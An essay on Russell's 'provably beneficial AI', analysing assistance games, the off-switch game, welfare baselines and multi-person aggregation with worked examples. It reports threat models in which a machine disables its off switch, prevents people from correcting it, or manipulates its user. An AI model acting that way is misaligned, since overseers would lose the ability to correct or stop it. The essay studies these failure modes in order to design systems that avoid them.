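# Can a machine that is uncertain about human values be proved to leave people better off?

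## The proposal that machines should be unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wants researchers to build "provably beneficial" artificial intelligence, meaning machines that come with a mathematical proof that people are better off having them. Engineers normally give a machine an objective and make it good at achieving it. Russell would have them build a machine that aims at whatever people want, starts out unsure what that is, and learns it by watching what people do. The assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea, which researchers can use to prove theorems about whether the machine benefits people.

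### Utility, probability and hidden state

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person likes better. For example, someone's utilities might be 10 for coffee, 6 for tea and 0 for no drink. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. If a café sells only coffee and runs out half the time, going there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for this person, so a guaranteed cup of tea, with a utility of 6, is the better choice.

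A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing any evidence. Bayesian updating revises them by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a machine gives even odds that its owner prefers coffee or tea, and the owner reaches for the coffee tin. If coffee lovers do that on 90% of mornings and tea lovers on 30%, the probability of "coffee" rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The 90% and the 30% are the machine's model of how people behave, so errors in that model carry over to the 0.75.

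A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions made over time. At each step, a decision-maker sees the current state of the world, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, so it has to act on probabilities, which it can improve by gathering evidence. A doctor who orders a test before choosing a treatment faces a POMDP, with the disease as the hidden state.

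The utility of a whole course of events is then the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Adding rewards this way assumes that preferences are stationary, meaning roughly that a person ranks two futures the same way whether they begin today or tomorrow.

### The trouble with a fixed objective

In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the usual approach to AI the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. Economists, statisticians and control engineers work the same way. A machine built this way, here called a fixed-objective machine, maximises one given reward function and does not treat anything the human does as evidence about that function.

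Russell objects that, outside a laboratory or a chess game, people almost never manage to write down everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

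A wrong objective would matter less if people could always stop the machine. Russell borrows an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 to explain why they might not be able to. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. If it is a capable enough planner, it will find that disabling the switch improves its chances. A machine with a wrong objective therefore has a reason to keep people from correcting it.

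Russell grants that a fixed-objective machine would serve people well if they could specify their objectives completely and correctly. He also does not think the objection covers large language models. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he said that these models do not optimise a fixed objective, because companies train them to imitate human behaviour. He worries instead that imitation leads them to pursue human goals for themselves.

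### Three principles

Russell set out his alternative in a 2017 essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, as three principles:

1. "The machine's purpose is to maximize the realization of human values." Russell adds that it has no aim of its own, self-protection included.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those human values are." It can learn more over time without ever becoming certain.
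3. Machines can find out what people value "by observing the choices that we humans make".

A machine built this way still has a permanent goal, to serve the human. If it watches its owner make coffee every morning, it should try to get coffee for the owner, not for itself. It does not know the owner's utility function, so it has value uncertainty, a probability distribution over what that function might be.

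People's choices don't always show what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. Russell himself gives chess as a counterexample, since one player usually loses, "but not on purpose". A machine that assumed every move was optimal would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The machine therefore always needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and the principles don't specify that model.

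Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) changed the wording slightly, replacing "values" with "preferences" and calling human behaviour the "ultimate source" of information about them. Russell wrote the principles for designers, not as rules for the machine to consult. He also wanted the machine's prior to be very broad, with some probability, even if tiny, on every logically possible preference. This matters because Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the human does.

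### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, had already given the proposal a mathematical form in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. It is a game in the technical sense that two players each make choices and the payoff depends on both. Unlike the players of most games, these two always receive the same payoff. The definition has these parts:

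- S, a set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the machine.
- T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, a set of possible preference types. A preference type, θ, fixes which utility function the human has.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive at each step. It depends on the human's true preference type.
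- P₀, a probability distribution over starting states and preference types. It contains the machine's prior over θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a preference type, θ, from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share the aim of maximising the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The machine's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the machine never observes the reward directly. Once play has begun, the human's actions are the machine's only evidence about θ.

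According to Russell, the human "knows" θ only in a weak sense and so cannot simply type it in. People act as if they knew their reward function but cannot write it down, much as they can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a human wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Under the machine's prior, every value of θ is equally likely, so the average is 1/2. Based on the prior alone, making 50 of each has an expected utility of 50, while making 90 of one item has an expected utility of 45.

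Now suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. When the machine sees two staples, it rules out every θ above 1/3, and its expected value for θ drops to 1/6. Ninety staples are now worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, while the mixed batch is still worth 50, so the machine makes 90 staples.

The human can also choose with the machine's reaction in mind, and the shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach it. When θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1.00. But the machine would respond to two staples by making 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best joint play,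 the human makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the machine would do so only at exactly one half.

That reason is the main thing the game adds to an earlier model. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a digital assistant that observes the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to find. In the folder case, the assistant estimates where the user is heading and offers shortcuts. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which only the goal is hidden. The user follows a fixed policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense", and the model treats that policy as part of the environment, so the user never adjusts to being watched.

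Fern and colleagues also noticed that an assistant's actions could leave the user worse off than having no assistant. In a simplified version of their model, they ruled this out by assuming that unneeded help does the user no harm. With that assumption, it follows almost automatically that the assistant benefits the user. A theorem about assistance games is interesting to the extent that it proves a benefit from a machine that is able to do harm.

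The "best joint play" in the office example also assumes that someone can program both players in advance, the human included. Under that assumption, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and that the machine needs to keep track of only the current state and its probabilities over θ. But they concede that programming both players is infeasible in reality. People and machines would have to arrive at matching policies on their own.

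Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work on that problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They credit both the 2014 and the 2016 models as early mathematical accounts of AI assistance, and they restate the game for repeated play. In each round the human sees θ and acts, the machine sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The value of θ may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The machine also sees the reward after each round, so it learns how well it has just served the human. This is much more information than the 2016 definition allows it.

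### From a desired theorem to a demand for guarantees

Russell used the phrase "provably beneficial" for a programme before he had the theorem to support it. His slides for the non-profit Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI in January 2017, *Provably Beneficial AI*, propose defining a formal problem, assuming that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, proving the "desired theorem" ("The human is provably better off with the robot"), and then moving the framework gradually towards reality. He spoke at Stanford under the same title on 13 March, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's listing, *Provably beneficial AI* (2017).

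In his essay of the same year, Russell made the stronger claim that the machine is already provably beneficial in some cases. He wrote that the result holds "at least in simple cases" and on assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)". His example was the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) about when a machine that is unsure of the human's utility has reason to leave its off switch working.

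Russell stated the claim more carefully after *Human Compatible*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists as a basic result that a machine solving an assistance game has "non-negative value to humans", under certain assumptions about its prior. This means only that people end up no worse off. He credits the result to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but the three theorems in that paper concern the reduction to a POMDP, the machine's best action once it has finished learning, and the human's reasons to teach. None of them compares how well off a human is with and without the machine.

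In his talks, Russell has continued to ask for proof but has been tentative about whether anyone has it. On 20 July 2024 he said that "provably beneficial" means "formal mathematical guarantees", and he asked for a problem whose solution people are sure to be happy with, however well the machine solves it. He said he thought that "under certain assumptions we can prove" that assistance games meet this requirement. In his abstract for *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk at Oxford on 27 February 2025, he wrote that the approach "seems promising" and has open questions. Michael Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Russell argued such guarantees "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI.

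On 29 January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that AI companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, though he added that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). In October he called for compulsory state certification of models before release, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). In the same interview he said that perfect alignment, meaning a machine that knows exactly what people want, is unattainable. If he is right, a useful guarantee has to cover a machine that doesn't fully know what people want. Which theorem of the form "the human is better off with the machine" has anyone proved, and on what assumptions?

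## What "better off" means: for whom, compared with what, and on whose average

To prove that people are better off with a machine, someone has to compare how well they do with it and how well they would have done otherwise. Theorems of this kind make the comparison in different ways, but they fit one template:

*For these humans, with these preference types, in these environments, expected utility with the machine is at least expected utility under the baseline.*

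An environment is a situation that the machine might face, such as a single yes-or-no decision or a long task. The baseline is whatever the theorem compares the machine with. A theorem also has to specify how the inequality treats the different preference types, θ:

- Benefit on average means that the inequality holds once everything is averaged over the prior. Some types may lose, as long as others gain enough.
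- Benefit for every type means that it holds for each θ taken separately.
- Benefit with high probability means that it holds for types that together have a probability of, say, 95%. There is no limit on how much the other 5% lose.

A machine benefits every type if and only if it benefits people on average under every prior, because a prior can put all its probability on one type.

### Baselines

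The obvious baseline is having no machine. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a machine's policy beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. Adding a constant to all of someone's utilities does not change their choices, so a researcher can assign 0 to the outcome without a machine.

A machine can leave people better off than if it were switched off, but worse off than if it had never been installed. Suppose a machine takes over a town's water supply, and the engineers who used to run it leave. The town's utility was 0 before the machine arrived, is −5 while it runs, and would be −30 if someone switched it off. Utility is 25 higher with the machine running than with it switched off, yet the town would be better off if nobody had installed it. Carey and Everitt therefore define a further requirement, caution, which a machine meets if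 shutting it down would still leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares its machine with an obedient one, which carries out every order. In the paper's model, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives the machine an order, and the machine either follows it or does something else. The paper defines the machine's "autonomy advantage" as the expected extra utility from letting it choose, so an obedient machine's autonomy advantage is 0.

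Russell offers his proposal as an alternative to the fixed-objective machine, so his argument depends most on comparing the two. But that comparison alone is an easy test, because a machine that leaves its owner 10 units worse off still beats a fixed-objective machine that leaves its owner 50 units worse off.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their learning algorithms with the pair of fixed policies, one for the human and one for the machine, that would have earned the most in hindsight. The algorithms earn at least about 63% of that pair's total, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. The result holds for any sequence of preference types fixed in advance, so it needs no prior. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists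 expect.

However, 63% of the ideal can be less than a person would earn alone. If the best pair of policies earns 0.5 a round and the human would earn 0.4 with an idle machine, the guarantee is only about 0.32. The guarantee also assumes that the human follows an algorithm designed for the purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells many people the same household machine, which could throw away the old papers in its owner's attic. Throwing them away is worth +10 for the 90% of owners who would like the space and −50 for the 10% who treasure the papers. Leaving the attic alone is worth 0 for everyone, and so is having no machine. The machine knows these percentages but doesn't know which type of owner it has.

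A fixed-objective machine whose reward is the average owner's utility would throw the papers away, since the average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, but one owner in ten would lose 50. A machine with value uncertainty can ask first and do what the owner says. If owners always answer correctly, the average gain from asking is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and nobody is harmed.

Now suppose each owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps from misreading the question. Owners who want the papers gone gain 10 only when they answer correctly, so they average 10(1 − e). Owners who treasure the papers lose 50 whenever they answer wrongly, so they average −50e. The overall average is 0.9 × 10(1 − e) − 0.1 × 50e = 9 − 14e. This is better than the +4 from not asking as long as e is below 5/14, or about 36%. But any e above 0 leaves the owners who treasure their papers worse off on average than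 with no machine.

| | No machine | Machine never asks | Machine asks, no errors | Machine asks, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who want the papers gone (90%) | 0 | +10 | +10 | +9 |
| Owners who treasure the papers (10%) | 0 | −50 | 0 | −5 |
| Average | 0 | +4 | +9 | +7.6 |

With a 10% error rate, a machine that asks gives a better average outcome than no machine or one that never asks. Who loses depends on the baseline. Owners who treasure their papers lose 5 compared with having no machine, but gain 45 compared with having one that never asks. In the second comparison, the other owners lose 1.

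The machine could ask twice and throw the papers away only if the owner says yes both times. If the errors are independent, this cuts the expected loss for owners who treasure their papers from 5 to 0.5, while the overall average falls from 7.6 to 7.24. More questions would reduce the loss further but never eliminate it. As long as owners can make mistakes, the machine can be sure of leaving no type of owner worse off than with no machine only if it never touches the papers, which makes the average 0.

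A guarantee of benefit with high probability does not limit how much people can lose. Throwing away everyone's papers leaves 90% of owners better off, so it meets a 90% guarantee whether the remaining owners lose 50 or 5,000.

Comparison with an obedient machine, which asks and then does what the owner says, also gives different results for the average and for individual types of owner. Once e is above 5/14, a machine that maximises the average will throw the papers away even when the owner says no. At e = 0.4, obeying averages 3.4 and overruling averages 4, so the machine has an autonomy advantage of 0.6. Overruling gains 4 for the owners who want the papers gone, but the owners who treasure them lose a further 30.

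### Russell's definition of 2017

In his 2017 essay, Russell called a machine provably beneficial when the human's expected reward is higher with the machine available, "regardless of what the human's actual reward function is", which means the benefit must hold for every type of human.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the paper behind the claim, Russell and three co-authors consider a machine with one possible action, worth U to the human. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow or stop it. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring is worth U or 0, whichever is larger.

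For an owner with U = −50, a machine that defers is worth 0, the same as a machine that is switched off. For an owner with U = +10, a machine that defers is worth 10, which is more than a machine that is switched off but the same as one that acts without asking. So under either baseline, the owner's expected reward is "no lower" for every type, but for some type it is not "higher". Russell's later phrase, "non-negative value to humans", is accurate.

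Even "no lower" holds only if asking does the owner no harm, as in the off-switch game. If answering the question annoys an owner slightly, a loss of 1, then an owner who treasures her papers ends up at −1 without having made any mistake.

The paper proves a strict gain, but the gain is an average over the machine's beliefs about U. Russell and his co-authors define Δ as the average value of deferring minus the average value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever average is higher. In the attic example, Δ is 9 − 4 = 5. They prove that, if the human is rational, Δ is above 0 whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

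This average is calculated from the point of view of the machine, or of a designer who doesn't know which owner will get the machine. The proofs assume that the machine's beliefs match the distribution from which preference types are drawn, so the machine is right about the average. But an owner who treasures her papers does not have a 90% chance of gaining 10.

Economists call an expectation "ex ante" if it is calculated before people know their own type and "interim" if it is calculated after. Russell likens his approach to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which other people's choices serve the designer's ends. Economists in that field often require that people gain at the interim stage, because someone who already knows what they want can refuse to take part. An owner who treasures her papers could likewise decline to buy the machine if she understood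 how it worked.

Most of the theorems show a benefit on average, partly because that is easy to prove. If a machine can choose to do nothing, the policy with the highest average can't average less than doing nothing. Milli and colleagues argue similarly that, because the machine could obey every order, its best policy does at least as well on average as obedience, which means its "autonomy advantage" is at least 0. They also prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the human is rational. The argument from averages doesn't extend to each type of person separately, because the policy with the best average may make one type worse off to benefit another.

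Averages also depend on how each type's utilities are scaled relative to the others', and people's choices don't determine that scale. An owner who treasures her papers would make the same choices if losing them counted as −10 instead of −50, provided all her other utilities shrank in proportion. With −10, throwing the papers away without asking averages +8, and asking does better only when e is below 1/10. Whether every type benefits doesn't depend on the scale, because checking this doesn't require adding one type's utility to another's.

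Carey and Everitt analyse a guarantee that applies to each type separately. A machine is non-obstructive for a list of utility functions if, under each one, the human does at least as well as if the machine shut down, where the human may behave differently under each function. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but shuts down whenever that is better for the user. If the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 under shutdown. The chatbot therefore fails the test, even though its present user does at least as well as under shutdown.

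### Preferences and welfare

In an assistance game, utility represents what the human prefers. Being better off usually means that a person's life goes better for them, which may differ from getting what they prefer. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a tradition in economics that treats satisfying preferences as a proxy for welfare. Li also describes two standard objections, that people may be misinformed and that they may have adapted their preferences to circumstances that leave them little choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a machine can satisfy people's preferences by shaping what they want.

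People also have preferences about things other than their own welfare. A parent might give up a holiday to pay for a child's music lessons. A machine that helps the parent do this satisfies the parent's preferences, whether or not it leaves the parent better off. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish "welfare preferences", about one's own welfare, from "all-things-considered preferences", which include moral and social concerns. The preferences that a training method elicits may not match either kind. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are reasonable evidence about their immediate welfare, but don't settle whether they would think such a model is a good thing after considering the law and the copyright holders.

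A defender of Russell's approach can reply that the preference type could stand for what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts, rather than whatever they want at the moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, since people often change their minds because they have learned something. But they object that preferences also drift, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and then the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. They also grant that a single reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh cost against quality.

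The reply works, but it makes the assumption about human rationality harder to satisfy. The algebra is the same whether U measures current wishes, informed preferences or welfare, but how often people choose in line with U changes. A theorem about welfare is worth more than one about wishes, but its assumptions are less likely to be true, because people can be mistaken about what is good for them. Suppose an owner wants her attic cleared because she doesn't know that the only copy of her late mother's memoir is up there. She is rational about what she wants, but if U measures her welfare, she is an owner with U = −50 who gives the wrong answer. If one in five of the owners with U = −50 is in her position and nobody else makes mistakes, the overall average falls from 9 to 8, and the owners with U = −50 lose 10 on average.

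Some preferences don't fit a utility function. A person choosing between two careers may think that neither is better but that they aren't equally good either. No single number for each career can represent that view, so there may be no answer to whether a machine left the person at least as well off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help such a person make an informed choice without trying to decide which career is best. They propose that machines meet agreed standards for the role of an assistant instead of maximising the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. They don't offer a definitive set of standards, so their proposal doesn't yet provide an inequality to prove.

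### More than one person

So far, each owner has had a separate machine. Suppose ten people share a house and a machine. Clearing the attic is worth +10 to nine of them and −50 to the tenth. The total is +40, so a machine that maximises the total clears the attic, even if it knows everyone's utilities exactly. Asking helped a single owner because the machine learned which type of owner it had. The shared house has both types, and more information doesn't help the tenth person. If the nine could each transfer 6 units of utility to the tenth, all ten would gain 4, but the transfer wouldn't change the total, so a machine that maximises the total has no reason to arrange it.

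Russell acknowledged in 2017 that machines would have to mediate between conflicting preferences, which he called a problem for social scientists as well as engineers. He also wrote that some people are evil, and that a machine must be able to filter out values incompatible with the general welfare. One test he suggested would exclude reward functions that place little or no value on other people's well-being, on the grounds that if everyone had such a function, nobody would get much reward. A machine that filters people's values this way can't promise to benefit everyone regardless of their reward function.

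The usual technical argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has four premises:

1. The machine's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are consistency conditions that make it choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
2. Each person's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so person i has a utility function Uᵢ.
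3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the machine. The options may be gambles.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are.

The machine's utility function must therefore be a weighted sum, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with weights that don't depend on the outcome.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights mean little unless people's utilities have a common unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. The second premise is also doubtful as a description of people. Li cites a study in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

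Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't guarantee that each person benefits. The third premise applies only when everyone agrees, so it doesn't protect the tenth person in the shared house. A veto would save that person from losing 50, but the other nine would forgo a combined 90. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work, even if most people would enjoy the results.

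*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when the fourth premise fails because people have different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

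A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, halving it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, and they get half each if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

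Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change as the robot learns if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. The robot multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been correct.

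Critch mainly wanted to make shared machines attractive enough that rival nations would not race to build their own. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, the loser would also have to honour the bet once the cake appeared.

Pareto-optimality alone guarantees little to any one person. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped Bob would leave Alice with less. Bob gets nothing, though he might have had half without the robot.

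Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, more than the 20 they would get from an even split, but those figures depend on beliefs that can't both be right. Let p be the true probability of a red cake, or any probability they could agree on. Alice's expected utility is then 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). For both to get more than 20, p would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/3 at once. So whatever the value of p, the robot has made at least one of them worse off than an even split would, and their average falls from 20 to 15.

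## Why a machine that can learn preferences beats one with a fixed objective

The machine in the attic example did better than the fixed-objective machine because it asked a question. Uncertainty alone would not have helped, because a machine that gets no evidence about its owner's preference type makes the same choices as one that is certain of a single reward function, the average of all those it considers possible.

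### Uncertainty without evidence

The proof takes two lines. Write P(θ) for the prior and V(π) for the human's expected utility under a policy π, averaged over the prior. Let R̄ be the average reward function, which assigns each state and action the reward Σ P(θ)R(s, a; θ). Suppose that θ has no influence on what happens, so that a policy leads to the same events with the same probabilities whoever the owner is. Then:

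V(π) = Σ P(θ) × E[R₀(θ) + γR₁(θ) + γ²R₂(θ) + …]

V(π) = E[R̄₀ + γR̄₁ + γ²R̄₂ + …]

The first line defines V. The second moves the average over θ inside the expectation, which is valid because the events have the same probabilities for every θ. A fixed-objective machine with the reward function R̄ maximises this same quantity, so the two machines rank all policies the same way.

In the attic example, R̄ is 4 for throwing the papers away and 0 for leaving them. A machine that can't ask the owner will throw them away, even though it assigns a 10% probability to the owner losing 50. Its probabilities of 90% and 10% work just like the weights that a fixed-objective machine might put on two goals.

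Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this equivalence in their office example. Once the human has made two items, the machine acts alone and learns nothing more, so its best action is the one with the highest average reward under its updated beliefs.

The condition is stricter than requiring that the machine observe nothing. If the owner can stop the machine, what happens depends on θ even if the machine never revises its probabilities. The off-switch game relies on this dependence.

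Expecting evidence later also changes what a machine should do now. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies a machine that learns nothing about θ until a random moment, when the human reveals the whole reward function. The paper proves that the value of any behaviour before that moment is the sum of two terms. The first is the average reward R̄ that the machine collects while it waits. The second is how well it could then serve the human from wherever it has ended up, averaged over all the reward functions the human might reveal. This term favours keeping options open, as an empty restaurant does by preparing for a range of possible orders. As the expected wait grows to infinity, the best the machine can do is maximise R̄.

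Suppose the owner of the attic is away for n days, always answers correctly, and values everything 10% less for each day of delay. Throwing the papers away today has an average value of 4. Waiting to ask has an average value of 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.3 for seven days and 3.9 for eight. So the machine waits if the owner will be back within a week, and otherwise throws the papers away today.

Turner and colleagues assume that the machine can't influence when the human corrects it. They warn that a machine sharing an environment with people might prevent those people from correcting it, to keep its options open.

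### The general comparison

Let π_F be the policy of some fixed-objective machine, whatever its reward function. A machine with value uncertainty, the same sensors and the same possible actions could follow π_F too. If π* is the policy with the highest V, then:

V(π*) = max V(π) ≥ V(π_F)

That is the whole proof. It doesn't require the human to be rational, only that the machine knows how each type of human behaves.

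The inequality is strict unless π_F is one of the best policies under the prior. Among machines that ignore all evidence, the one that maximises R̄ does best. For a single decision, learning beats that machine if and only if no single action is best after every possible observation. In the attic example, with a 10% error rate, the best action depends on the answer, so learning does better. With a 40% error rate, throwing the papers away is best after either answer, so learning gains nothing.

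The proof depends on three assumptions. One is that the machine chooses its policy using the same prior that people use to judge the result. If the real mix of owners differs from this prior, π* is the best policy for the wrong mix, and π_F may do better for the real one.

The proof also assumes perfect optimisation. A machine that finds a policy within 2 units of the best can fall up to 2 units below π_F. The machine that learns preferences also has the harder problem to solve. Turner and colleagues point out that computers can solve ordinary Markov decision processes efficiently, whereas solving partially observable ones is PSPACE-hard, meaning that computer scientists generally believe no efficient solution exists. With equal computing power, the fixed-objective machine may therefore come much closer to its own optimum.

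Finally, the proof requires that people not behave worse because the machine is a learner. Suppose owners know that the fixed-objective machine never asks, so those who treasure their papers lock the attic. The machine clears only the other attics, and owners average 9. Owners of the machine that asks leave their attics unlocked, and with 10% errors they average 7.6. The proof still holds if people react only to what a machine does, since a learner that copied π_F would get the same reactions, but it fails if they react to what they believe about the machine. People who trust a machine more may well check it less.

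### How much of this is true by definition

Most of the theorem's result follows from its definition of "best". The best member of a set is at least as good as any other member, and "best" is defined here by the same measure used to compare the machines. The argument would work equally well for a machine that maximised the number of paperclips and was judged by how many it made.

A fixed-objective machine with the owner's true utility function does at least as well as any learner, for every type of owner. It can choose the best policy for each θ separately, while the learner must use one policy for all of them until it can tell them apart. So the proof also doesn't show that uncertainty is good in itself, although Russell wrote that the machine's initial uncertainty "turns out to be crucial".

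The office example shows the same order. With only the prior, the machine produces output worth 50. If the human's choice shows which third of the range θ lies in, the output is worth 75, 75 or 50 with equal probability, which averages 66.7. A machine that knew θ exactly would average 67.8.

| Average utility of the machine's action | No evidence | Learns from the human | Knows the true utility function |
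|---|---|---|---|
| Attic, owners wrong 10% of the time | 4 | 7.6 | 9 |
| Office supplies | 50 | 66.7 | 67.8 |

The case for a machine that learns preferences depends on engineers being unable to write down the true objective function. This is very plausible, but no theorem about assistance games proves it.

Engineers could even reproduce the learner's behaviour exactly with a fixed objective, by rewarding a machine for clearing an attic when the owner says yes and leaving it alone when the owner says no. This machine would not have to treat the answers as evidence, but its designers would have to foresee every question worth asking and decide what the machine should do with each answer. A learner works this out from its prior and its model of the human.

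### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of this argument in 1967. An agent has to choose one act from a finite set. It can choose now, or first make an observation and then choose. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of act f now and EU(f | O) for its expected utility after observation O. Good proved that:

Σ P(O) × max EU(f | O) ≥ max EU(f)

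The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. Let g be the best act now. If the agent looks and then does g anyway, its expected utility, averaged over the possible observations, is still EU(g). Choosing the best act after each observation can't average less, so the inequality holds. This is the policy-inclusion argument again, since the better-informed agent could always look and then ignore what it saw.

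In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem needs these premises:

1. The agent maximises expected utility.
2. Looking is free, meaning that it changes neither the available acts nor the utilities of their outcomes.
3. The agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayesian updating and then choose the best act.
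4. Exactly one of the possible observations will occur, and the agent will know which.
5. Looking doesn't affect the facts on which the success of the acts depends.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is "clearly false" without such premises. The second premise fails for someone about to watch a recorded football match, who has a good reason not to look up the score because knowing it would spoil the match.

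Good's theorem applies to a machine that listens to a person's answer and then decides for itself. In the attic example, when 40% of the answers are wrong, such a machine does no worse on average than if it had never asked, but a machine that always obeys the answer does worse. The theorem's proof assumes that the machine can ignore the answer, which an obedient machine can't do.

### Machines that would refuse to ask

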